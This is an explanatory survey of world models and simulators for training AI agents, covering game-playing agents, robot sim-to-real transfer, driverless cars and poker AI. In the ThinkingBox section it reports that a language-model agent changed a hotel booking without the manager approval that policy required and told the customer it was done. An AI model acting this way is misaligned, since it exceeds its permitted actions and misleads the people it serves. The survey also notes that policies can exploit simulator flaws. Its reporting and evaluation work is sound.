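Finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft is a well-known test. A player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig for ore, in a world that is different every time. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer was the first algorithm to find diamonds from scratch without human data or a planned series of easier tasks. Every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps, but those steps took place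 in the real game.

Dreamer 4 learned without playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and a reward model to recognise events labelled in the recordings, such as obtaining an item. Finally, they trained the policy further inside the world model.

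The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, but found diamonds in only 0.7 per cent. A large vision-language model that learned only by imitating the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Practice inside the model helped more on the harder items, as one would expect if it taught the policy something that imitation had not.

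Human players also tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. They completed five in the best earlier model they tried, which tended to fill the scene with structures nobody had built. But Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed without cause.

Recordings that include the players' actions are scarcer than plain video, but Hafner and colleagues found that the model needed relatively few of them. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions improved at least 85 per cent as much as they did with the full set of actions. This could matter in fields with plenty of footage but few records of the actions people took, although the footage must still show the consequences of the relevant actions.

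### How long generated worlds stay accurate

Other models generate a scene that a user can walk through with a keyboard. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) presents a 60-minute session with no perceptible loss of visual quality, and *LongForcing* (2026) samples sessions of up to 24 hours. These demonstrations show that the images can stay convincing for a long time, but a policy training in such a world also needs the layout to stay consistent, so that a door is in the same place when the policy returns to it.

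*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sending 12 models along a route and back, then comparing three-dimensional reconstructions of the two journeys. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average memory score fell from 65 in sessions of up to 15 seconds to 41 in sessions of 30 to 60 seconds. The average score for following commands fell only from 83 to 80. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 had the highest memory score in the longer sessions, at 62. LingBot-World 2.0, the model behind the 60-minute session, followed commands as well in the longer sessions as in the shorter ones, but its memory score fell from 72 to 35.

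*WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports longer tests, of up to three minutes, in which ten models scored between 3.8 and 6.5 out of 10 for memory. When the camera returned to a place from a new direction, the models often generated an entirely different scene. A vision-language model gave the scores, so small differences between models may mean little, but a viewer can easily see that the scenes have changed.

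A learned model can also generate a consistent world and still be wrong about what an action does. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded real robots picking fruit, pouring water, hanging towels and opening drawers, then gave several models the starting image and the robot's movements from each recording. The best model scored 72.5 out of 100 for predicting the physical outcomes in the first 30 seconds, and 60.3 over full episodes of about two minutes. It was better at predicting where the robot's arm would go than what would happen to the objects. In one example, the real gripper missed the fruit but a model showed it succeeding, so a policy trained in that model could be rewarded for movements that miss the fruit in reality.

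Language models can act as simulators too, by describing what happens after each action an agent takes. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. An agent completed 97 per cent of the tasks in a simulator made by prompting a language model. When the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, only 3 per cent succeeded. The simulator had allowed actions that the game does not support, then continued as if they had worked. With the paper's method, Trace2Env, the agent succeeded 88 per cent of the time in the simulator and 85 per cent in the replay. On a set of science tasks, it succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time in the simulator and 60 per cent in the replay.

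Some language-model simulators lose accuracy slowly. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports that about 96 per cent of checks on the simulated state passed in the first five steps, and between 89 and 92 per cent passed after step 25. Training on these simulated experiences still improved small agents by as much as 47 percentage points, so a simulator can be useful without being exact, but all the environments were turn-based and text-based. *From Word to World* (2025) found that such simulators stay consistent in well-structured settings and tend to drift in open-ended ones. They were also less reliable with weaker agents, whose odd choices led to situations unlike those in the training data.

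### Why a one per cent error can cost half the return

Suppose a shop has a customer who pays one unit every week. In reality, there is a 1 per cent chance each week that the customer leaves for good, but the shop's model assumes that customers never leave. The shop also values each week's payment at 99 per cent of the previous week's, a *discount* of 0.99. According to the model, the customer is worth

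1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

The chance that the customer is still there after *t* weeks is 0.99^*t*, which falls to one half after 69 weeks. The true value is therefore

1 + (0.99 × 0.99) + (0.99 × 0.99)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.25.

The model correctly predicts 99 per cent of what can happen in any week, but it overestimates the total by 49.75 units out of a possible 100. Lobel and Parr (2024) proved in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that a model error of this size cannot throw off the estimate for a given policy by more than that amount. An older formula put the limit at 99 because it counted the same misplaced probability more than once.

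The damage from errors in a learned model depends heavily on how far ahead the system has to look. A 1 per cent error can reduce the return by at most 8 per cent with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen steps away, but by as much as 91 per cent with a discount factor of 0.999.

The loss can be larger when the model is used to choose a policy, because its estimates may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. Lobel and Parr's limit on the loss is then twice as large, or 99.5 units in this example. A model that is 99 per cent accurate on the behaviour of the policy that collected its data may also be much less accurate on the new policy's behaviour. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the calculation with an extra term for the difference between the two policies.

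These worst cases assume that an error is permanent, like the loss of the customer, but many errors are temporary. If Dreamer 4's model predicts the wrong distance to a tree, the policy may waste a few seconds in the real game and then recover. MuZero starts each search from the real position, so a mistake in one imagined line does not carry over to the next decision. But reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a high score in the model, including actions that only work there, so it does not sample the model's errors at random.

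### Keeping the model's errors in check

The simplest remedy is to keep the imagined sequences short. MBPO, a method described in the survey *World Models* (2026), starts each sequence from a real recorded situation. The sequences are one step long at first and grow to as many as 25 steps. The policy trains on a mixture of imagined and real data. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, 78 per cent of 25-step sequences contain no error, compared with 37 per cent of 100-step sequences. But the system must rely on a learned value for everything that happens after the sequence ends.

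Another remedy is to penalize uncertainty. Developers train several models on the same data and lower an action's predicted reward when the models disagree. If the predicted reward is 10, the disagreement is 3 and the penalty is twice the disagreement, the action scores 4. The policy then learns to choose a familiar action with a reward of 6 on which all the models agree. This works less well when the models share a mistake, which can easily happen because they learned from the same data. It also steers the system away from untried actions, some of which may be better. Dreamer 4 has a related safeguard that penalizes the policy for moving too far from what the recorded players did.

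Developers can address the problem most directly by running the updated policy in the real environment, recording where the model was wrong and retraining the model on the new data. *From Word to World* recommends this kind of anchoring for open-ended settings. It takes a few more hours of computing for a video game, but for an election campaign it could mean waiting for the next election, and the voters may also have changed by then.

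### Copies of business software

A replica written as ordinary software doesn't drift this way. If an agent cancels a booking at step 3, the database still shows the cancellation at step 300. The replica's errors come from what the programmers left out or got wrong.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a program built largely at Microsoft that imitates the systems behind a shop, a hotel booking service, a car insurer and two companies' internal help desks. It restores the same starting records before each attempt. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses the tools provided to look things up and make changes. Checks written for each task then examine the records the agent leaves behind.

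The agent has to pass every check. If a customer wants a refund for one item, the refund must appear on the right order, and no other order may change. The agent can reach that result in any way, and in most tasks its own account of what it did does not affect whether it passes. In 30 of the 507 tasks, its final message must also meet conditions such as including a required disclosure.

This scoring exposes failures that a polite reply would hide. In one task, a traveller wants to move from a suite to a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded the difference and told the traveller everything was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts.

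The same training raised the model's average success rate across the benchmark from 51.7 to 60.8 per cent, slightly above the 58.3 per cent of OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra. The number of tasks it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, but it still failed at least once on the other 400. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest average at 66.5 per cent, passed 47.5 per cent of the tasks every time.

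Running attempts in a replica takes little more than computing time, but building the replica takes a good deal of skilled work. Each of the five settings in ThinkingBox has between 27 and 38 tools and a written company policy of up to 3,684 words. Every task needs its own starting records, customer and checks. Li and colleagues also had to remove tasks with broken tools, unclear goals or outcomes that a program could not verify. Removing the unverifiable tasks leaves only the part of office work that already has a checkable result. Patel expects AI to take over copying applications, which would reduce the labour, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a correct outcome.

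The evidence is weakest on whether these gains carry over to real software. The model was trained and tested in ThinkingBox, on different tasks but with the same kind of tools and customers. The databases hold between 72 and 231 rows each, and the simulated customers cooperate and never change their minds about what they want. A real company has far more records, and its customers may be confused or dishonest. The ALFWorld experiment suggests testing this directly by giving the agent the same tasks in the replica and the original system and comparing the results. A company could do this safely with a test copy of its own software, but the test would still lack real customers.

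## Robots trained in imperfect simulators

Robot researchers have years of experience with training a policy in a copy of an environment and then testing it in the original. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and none of them breaks when it falls. But no physical simulator is exact, and a policy usually does worse on the real machine. This loss of performance is the *sim-to-real gap*. If a policy π earns an average return of *J*_sim(π) in the simulator and *J*_real(π) in the world, the gap is

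|*J*_sim(π) − *J*_real(π)|.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the gap in a policy's performance from the differences between the simulator and the world that cause it. A policy that is robust to those differences can perform equally well in both, even when the differences are large. A small performance gap isn't enough, though, because a policy that fails in both also has no gap.

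### Where physical simulators go wrong

Many of the errors come from how simulators model contact between objects. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators usually treat objects as rigid and reduce contact to a few points with a simple friction rule, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip in reality.

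Motors and sensors are also sources of error. Many simulators assume that a motor produces the commanded force immediately, but real motors lag, their gears have some play, and they weaken as the battery drains. Simulators often add simple random noise to cameras and other sensors, whereas the errors of real sensors depend on movement, temperature and lighting. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting such inaccuracies.

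Engineers can reduce these errors through *system identification*, which means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match. But the same measurements may fit more than one simulator. Suppose a robot pushes a block across a table at a steady speed and measures the force. A 2-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.3 needs about 5.9 newtons, and so does a 3-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2. Either setting predicts the push correctly, but lifting the heavier block takes 50% more force. A simulator that passes every test on one task can therefore be badly wrong about another.

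### Varying the simulator at random

The best-known remedy, *domain randomization*, trains the policy in many different simulators instead of one. Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, such as mass, friction and motor delay, and let *p* be the distribution from which the designers draw them. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

*J*(π) = E_{ξ∼*p*} [*R*(π, ξ)],

where *R*(π, ξ) is the policy's expected return under the settings ξ and E is the average over all the settings drawn. The hope, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes it, is that the real world falls somewhere within the training range.

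Suppose a robot can walk with a fast gait that scores 10 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, or a cautious gait that scores 7 on both. In a simulator with only dry floors, training selects the fast gait. If half the simulated floors are wet, the fast gait averages 5, so training selects the cautious one. The robot can then cope with wet floors but scores 3 points less on every dry one, even if the real building never has a wet floor. Training selects the cautious gait whenever more than 30 per cent of the simulated floors are wet, so the result depends on the proportion of wet floors the designers choose.

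A policy with memory can avoid some of this drop in performance. If the robot can tell from its first few steps whether the floor is wet, it can use the better gait each time and average nearly 8.5.

### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used randomization to train a human-like robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the learned policy only had to manipulate the cube. A separate network located the cube from camera images. Training this network with randomization raised its error in judging the cube's orientation from about 4 degrees to 6.5 in simulation, but cut it from about 129 degrees to 7.8 in reality.

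The researchers used a program to widen the ranges for the policy. Training began with a single simulator based on measurements of the real robot. The program regularly set one property, such as friction or the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, although gravity on Earth is close to 9.8 everywhere.

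The researchers compared several policies on the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target positions. They counted how many targets in a row each policy reached, up to 50, in 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

| Randomization in training | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small ranges | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
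| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, very large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy trained on hand-set ranges and the one trained on the large automatic ranges, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. The hand-set policy scored slightly higher in simulation but only a fifth as high on the real hand. It was tested in simulation on the same ranges it had trained on, so its score there was little evidence of how it would handle other conditions. The two policies with the widest ranges also had more training, which probably accounts for some of their lead.

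For the Rubik's cube, the best policy had the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A full test required 43 successful moves in a row, counting both turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. In ten trials, the robot hand got at least halfway six times and finished twice. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the hand relied on cameras to read the angles, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

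The policy's memory seems to have helped it adjust to the particular cube and hand it had, as the floor example suggests. In simulation, its first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later flips eventually took about 4. The researchers could also predict the cube's size from the network's internal state with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

### ANYmal's motors and its teacher

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Standard physics described its rigid legs well, but its motors had springs, delays and layers of control software that nobody could model accurately. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich therefore trained a small network to predict each motor's force from its recent movements and commands. Because the robot has 12 identical motors, less than four minutes of recording produced more than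 a million examples.

The researchers put this network inside the simulator and trained walking policies there. They also trained one policy with idealized motors and another with a conventional motor model that they had spent more than a week tuning. On the real robot, neither of these could take a single step without falling. A running policy trained with the learned motor model reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, whose previous record was 1.2. The simulator was still wrong in other respects, so the researchers varied the robot's simulated masses by up to 15 per cent.

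The next step was rough ground, where a robot without cameras has to work out from its own joints and balance sensors what it is standing on. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, found that reinforcement learning with only these sensors failed to produce a walking policy in a reasonable time. They first trained a *teacher* policy that received information only a simulator can supply, such as the exact shape of the ground, the friction and the forces on each foot. They then trained a *student* to copy the teacher using a recent history of the robot's own sensor readings. The student's training minimized

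(ā − *a*)² + (l̄ − *l*)²,

where ā is the teacher's action and *a* the student's, and l̄ is the teacher's internal summary of the terrain and *l* the student's estimate of it. The student controlled the simulated robot during this training, so the teacher also showed it what to do in situations that resulted from its own mistakes.

All the simulated ground was rigid, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, undergrowth and running water. In an underground robotics competition, the policy controlled two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure. The robot also climbed steps up to 13.4 centimetres high while carrying a 10-kilogram load, nearly a quarter of its weight, although the researchers had never simulated such a load. But the robot had to feel its way, so it walked cautiously and would have walked off a cliff if told to.

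ANYmal's performance in mud and snow is better evidence than a successful test on hard floors because it shows that a simulator can omit a whole kind of terrain and still train a useful policy. A plausible reason is that mud mainly makes the robot's feet slip or get stuck, and the robot had already practiced recovering from both on rigid steps and slippery slopes.

### The Swift racing drone

A racing drone flies close to its physical limits, so it can't fly very cautiously. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) introduces Swift, a drone system that raced three human champions around a course of seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races, including most of its races against each pilot, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time.

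The researchers first trained a policy in simulation, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They then used it to fly the drone around the real course for about 50 seconds while an external camera system tracked the drone's true position. They compared this flight with the simulator's predictions and estimated the errors in the drone's acceleration and in the position it computed for itself. They added both errors to the simulator and trained the policy further.

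Swift's developers did not randomize the drone's physics. In simulated tests with more realistic air resistance or sensor errors, a policy trained with randomization did not complete a single lap, while Swift's method succeeded every time. That comparison favoured Swift because it had real flight data and the other policy did not. The rival methods did better when the researchers gave them the same data on sensor errors, but only Swift completed the course reliably.

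*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) varied the amounts of real data and randomization separately. A few measured runs closed most of the gap between simulation and reality. Once any real data was available, training with simulator settings fitted to it worked better than randomizing around those settings. These results came from a system whose settings could be identified from the data, which was not true of the pushed block's mass and friction.

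Fifty seconds of data was enough partly because Swift flew the same drone around the same course. Kaufmann and colleagues note that changes in lighting could make Swift fail, and that it had not learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can do. The corrections made the simulator accurate for the flying the race required, which is much easier than making it accurate everywhere.

### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

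Humanoid robots trained in simulation can now walk to objects and handle them. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (December 2025) presented a humanoid that trained in simulation and then opened real doors using camera images. The humanoid in *SUGAR* (2026) succeeded in 6 to 9 of 10 real attempts at each of six tasks, such as carrying a box and standing a bottle upright. But that system used motion capture, which few homes or workplaces would have.

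*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk up to an object and grasp it, using only simulation, with more than 150,000 scenes. The robot succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time in real scenes it had not encountered before. At first, the policy copied a scripted controller that received the object's exact position and tracked the stage of the task. The policy had neither, and its performance levelled off at a low level even with more examples.

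Reinforcement learning then improved the policy beyond this limit. The researchers reset the simulator to exactly the same state eight times, compared the eight attempts and reinforced what the successful ones had done. They couldn't have done this on a real robot, because nobody can return a robot and a room to exactly the same state. Even an inexact simulator can therefore let researchers replay a task, which Patel considers very important.

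Training in simulation can even work better than training on real data. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built simulated copies of real scenes from smartphone images. Operators guided a simulated robot through 45 demonstrations, and a program adapted these into 4,800 successful ones. When the simulated robot stopped slightly away from its target, the program could move the furniture to match and try again.

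Policies trained only on these simulated demonstrations completed 66.7 per cent of attempts at three long tasks on a real humanoid, 20 percentage points more than policies trained on real demonstrations in matched conditions. Across five kinds of changed conditions, the method raised real-world success from 23 to 69 per cent without any more real demonstrations. The quantity and variety of the simulated data presumably compensated for its inaccuracy.

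Simulators may also help researchers choose between policies. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared three kinds of policy on opening a fridge, handling a cup and taking objects from a conveyor, and found the same overall ranking in simulation and on a real humanoid. This is weak evidence, because two random rankings of three policies would agree one time in six. The researchers also trained separate policies for the simulator and the real robot, so their results don't measure how much a single policy's performance drops when it moves from one to the other.

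### Why walking and flying transferred first

Almost all of a walking robot's contact with the world is between its feet and the ground, and a drone in normal flight touches nothing. Rayyan and colleagues add that a walking policy can work from a few measurements of the robot's own body, whereas a policy that handles objects has to recognise them in images. Training an object-handling policy also requires many simulated objects and rooms, which take considerable work to make.

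Handling objects also leaves less room for error. A walking robot can often recover from a slip with its next step, but a hand that drops a cube has failed. The cube was hard to simulate because its 26 pieces rub against one another and jam if a face is slightly out of line. Cloth, food and cables are harder still because they change shape, and most robot simulators assume that objects are rigid. Estimating mass and friction more accurately can't correct that assumption.

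The door and fetching results show that the difference is one of degree. But a success rate of about 70 per cent in a few tasks is well short of ANYmal's four hours without a failure, and a household robot would have to handle far more kinds of objects than these experiments included.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars face a more open world than any of these robots. Their developers use simulators to rehearse events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road, and to test new software on recorded journeys. If the new software brakes earlier than the car did in the recording, the simulator has to predict how the drivers behind would have reacted. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulated people typically follow preset patterns with a few basic reactions, which makes such predictions a weak point.

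Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and according to its own analyses, its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This is evidence that a machine can drive well among people whose behaviour nobody can simulate exactly. It doesn't show how much of the skill came from simulation, because Waymo also had a lot of real driving to learn from.

In November 2026, however, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations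 of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The safety record and the ban are compatible, because cars can have a low average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in an uncommon situation. Training a policy on its average score across simulated situations has the same weakness. If one simulated journey in a thousand includes a construction zone, a policy that fails in all of them loses only a thousandth of the possible score, and if the simulator contains none, it loses nothing. Developers can give such situations more weight once they know about them. Waymo's failures may have had nothing to do with simulation, but they came after years of driving on real roads, so real-world practice hadn't removed the problem either.

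### Error bounds in physics and in markets

These results refute the claim that search-and-learning systems need an exact simulator. But a rough simulator of a market or a negotiation may not be good enough. The robot researchers could estimate in advance how wrong their simulators were likely to be, which may not be possible in those cases. Hwangbo and colleagues, for example, expected errors of up to about 20 per cent in their figures for how ANYmal's mass was distributed. *Learning When to Stop* cites mathematical bounds on the sim-to-real gap under randomization, but these are useful only if the range of simulators includes something close to the real system.

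Suppose a shop trains a pricing policy in a simulated market. The designers don't know how strongly customers respond to prices, so they randomize the response, with a 1 per cent change in price moving sales by 1 to 3 per cent. In the real market, a rival matches every price cut but ignores every increase. A cut then gains the shop few customers while an increase loses it many, and no single number in the range describes both. The simulator's error is in its structure, as it is when a simulator treats cloth as rigid.

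The designers could add a rival to the simulator, but they would have to decide which kinds to include. If they included every kind they could imagine, the policy might become as overcautious as the robot that expects wet floors. The real rival might also change its strategy in response to the policy, whereas friction stays the same after a robot learns to walk.

Some markets and negotiations have limits that designers could use. A buyer can't spend more than it can raise, and an auction has fixed rules. A company that makes thousands of similar sales a day could also run several policies in both the simulator and the market, then check whether those that do better in the simulator also do better in the market. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this kind of test for robots. A company negotiating a merger couldn't run a comparable series of trials, and what it learned about one counterpart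 might not apply to the next.

Swift's victories over people are not evidence on this point, because its policy ignored the other drone and flew for the fastest time whether it was ahead or behind. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent.

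## Hidden information and human opponents

Card games and war games have exact rules that a program can simulate any number of times, but each player lacks information that the others have. Because the simulator is exact, these games isolate the question of whether search and learning can cope with opponents. Programs now beat the best people at several of these games, but they needed a different kind of search from AlphaZero's. The reason their training works also doesn't apply to games in which players form alliances or negotiate.

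### Why a position has no single value

AlphaZero's search compares moves by the values of the positions they lead to. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. Suppose one player writes down a move and the other replies without seeing it. If the second player picks each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero to the first player. A search that looks one move ahead therefore rates choosing rock every time as no worse than mixing the three. But an opponent who notices will switch to paper, and then rock is worth −1.

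The value of a move can depend on how often the player makes it. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The best strategy is then to play rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three moves average zero, so a search can't work out the right proportions from the moves' values. Similarly, bluffing in poker with a large bet works only if the player also makes large bets with strong hands.

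### Equilibrium and regret matching

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players at equilibrium choose each move at random a third of the time. Equilibrium is especially useful in a *two-player zero-sum game*, where one player wins whatever the other loses. If the rules favour neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, that player will not win on average either, but in poker, opponents make mistakes that lose them money even against a player who ignores their habits.

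*Regret matching* is a way to find an equilibrium through repeated play. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, trace it to Hart and Mas-Colell (2000). After each round, the player calculates how much more each alternative move would have earned and adds this *regret* to that move's running total. In the next round, the player chooses moves with probabilities proportional to their positive totals, or with equal probabilities if no total is positive.

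The table follows one player for three rounds, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The numbers are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Probabilities | Player's move | Opponent's move | Regret added | New totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | Paper | Rock | −1, 0, −2 | 0, 3, 0 |

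In round 1, the player lost a point. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. By round 4, only paper has a positive total regret, so the player is certain to choose it, and an opponent who expects this can win by playing scissors.

The useful result is the average strategy over all rounds. After three rounds, it is 17 per cent rock, 39 per cent paper and 44 per cent scissors, still far from equal. But if both players use regret matching in a zero-sum game, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium, as Nebel and Mattmüller explain in their lecture slides on game theory.

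### Libratus and Pluribus

*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) applies this idea to every decision in a longer game. In poker, a decision point consists of everything the player can see, namely their own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. The program plays a hand against itself, then returns to each of one player's decisions and calculates what the alternatives would have earned. It can do this because it controls both sides and knows their strategies. It then chooses the alternatives with more regret more often. CFR therefore relies heavily on exact rules and on being able to replay the same hand. In two-player zero-sum games, its average strategy also converges to an equilibrium.

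Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many for a program to visit even once. Libratus, developed by Brown and Sandholm (2017), first computed a rough strategy for the whole game by solving a smaller version that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical. In the later betting rounds, it computed a more detailed strategy for the situation it was in.

Libratus could not solve that situation in isolation, because the right way to play one hand depends on how the player would have played others. It therefore searched for a strategy that would leave the opponent no better off than the rough strategy did, whichever cards the opponent held. Each night, it calculated responses to the unfamiliar bet sizes its opponents had used most that day. It made little attempt to exploit their mistakes, because departing from equilibrium to do so would have made it exploitable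 too.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker against four leading professionals and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) Strong professionals usually win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

Pluribus applied similar methods to six-player poker, where playing an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. It won by 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, so the evidence is weaker than for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm had no proof that its training would reach an equilibrium, and aimed instead to beat strong players consistently. Poker may suit this approach unusually well because its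 rules forbid players from cooperating.

### Search over beliefs

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues made AlphaZero's kind of search work in poker by changing what counts as a position. In their example game, each player has one of 52 cards, but only a referee can see the players' cards. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. The referee then chooses an action using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card.

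Everyone can use these announcements to update their beliefs. Suppose a player is equally likely to hold an ace or a two, and announces that they would always raise with the ace and raise half the time with the two. If the referee raises, the probability of an ace becomes 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. Both players know this probability, so the game no longer has any private information. A position now consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might have. In a two-player zero-sum game, each position has a single value.

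The researchers' program, ReBeL, trains a value network on these positions and uses CFR to search ahead from them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why the network needs the probabilities. The public events alone don't determine a value, and a network that used a player's private card would evaluate a position that the opponent cannot respond to.

A human opponent doesn't announce any probabilities, so ReBeL bases its beliefs about the opponent's hand on the strategy from a randomly chosen step of its own search. These beliefs may be wrong, but Brown and colleagues proved that the program still plays close to an equilibrium on average if its value network is accurate. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, the professional who had done best against Libratus, by 16.5 big blinds per 100 hands over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 6.9.

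*Student of Games* (2021) presents a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information. The algorithm plays strongly at chess and Go, which have no hidden information. It also beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit poker and the best previous program at Scotland Yard, in which a team of detectives hunts a player whose location is usually secret.

### Stratego and Generals.io

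ReBeL's list of probabilities grows with the number of hidden hands or arrangements a player could have. A Texas hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, but there are more than 10^33 ways to arrange a player's pieces in Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose types the other cannot see.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoided this problem by not using search. Its program, DeepNash, learned through self-play designed to approach an equilibrium. It reached third place among players on the Gravon games website, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

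A later program, Ataraxos, uses search again. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a belief network on games the program had played against itself, where the identity of every piece was available. Before each move, this network generates likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces. The program plays out its options under those arrangements, up to 40 turns ahead, raises the probabilities of the moves that did better, and then picks a move at random using the new probabilities. The belief network models the opponent as playing like Ataraxos, so the program needs no data on human play.

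Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. The match lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses in a strategy that did not change. At the 2025 world championship, the program won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. A version for Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's top four players. Training the main program took 163 million games but cost only a few thousand dollars, and the self-play training used about one five-hundredth as much computation as DeepNash.

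Search is not always necessary to beat the best human players. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online war game in which players see only part of the map. The program learned through plain self-play, with a reward based only on winning or losing, and training took seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

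### Games with more than one stable convention

A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but it doesn't matter which one self-play finds, because a strategy from one equilibrium is still safe against an opponent who learned another. A program can therefore prepare for human opponents by playing only against itself.

The guarantee does not hold in other games. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a place on a circular beach, as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. But if each seller picks a different arrangement and takes their own place in it, two of them may end up side by side.

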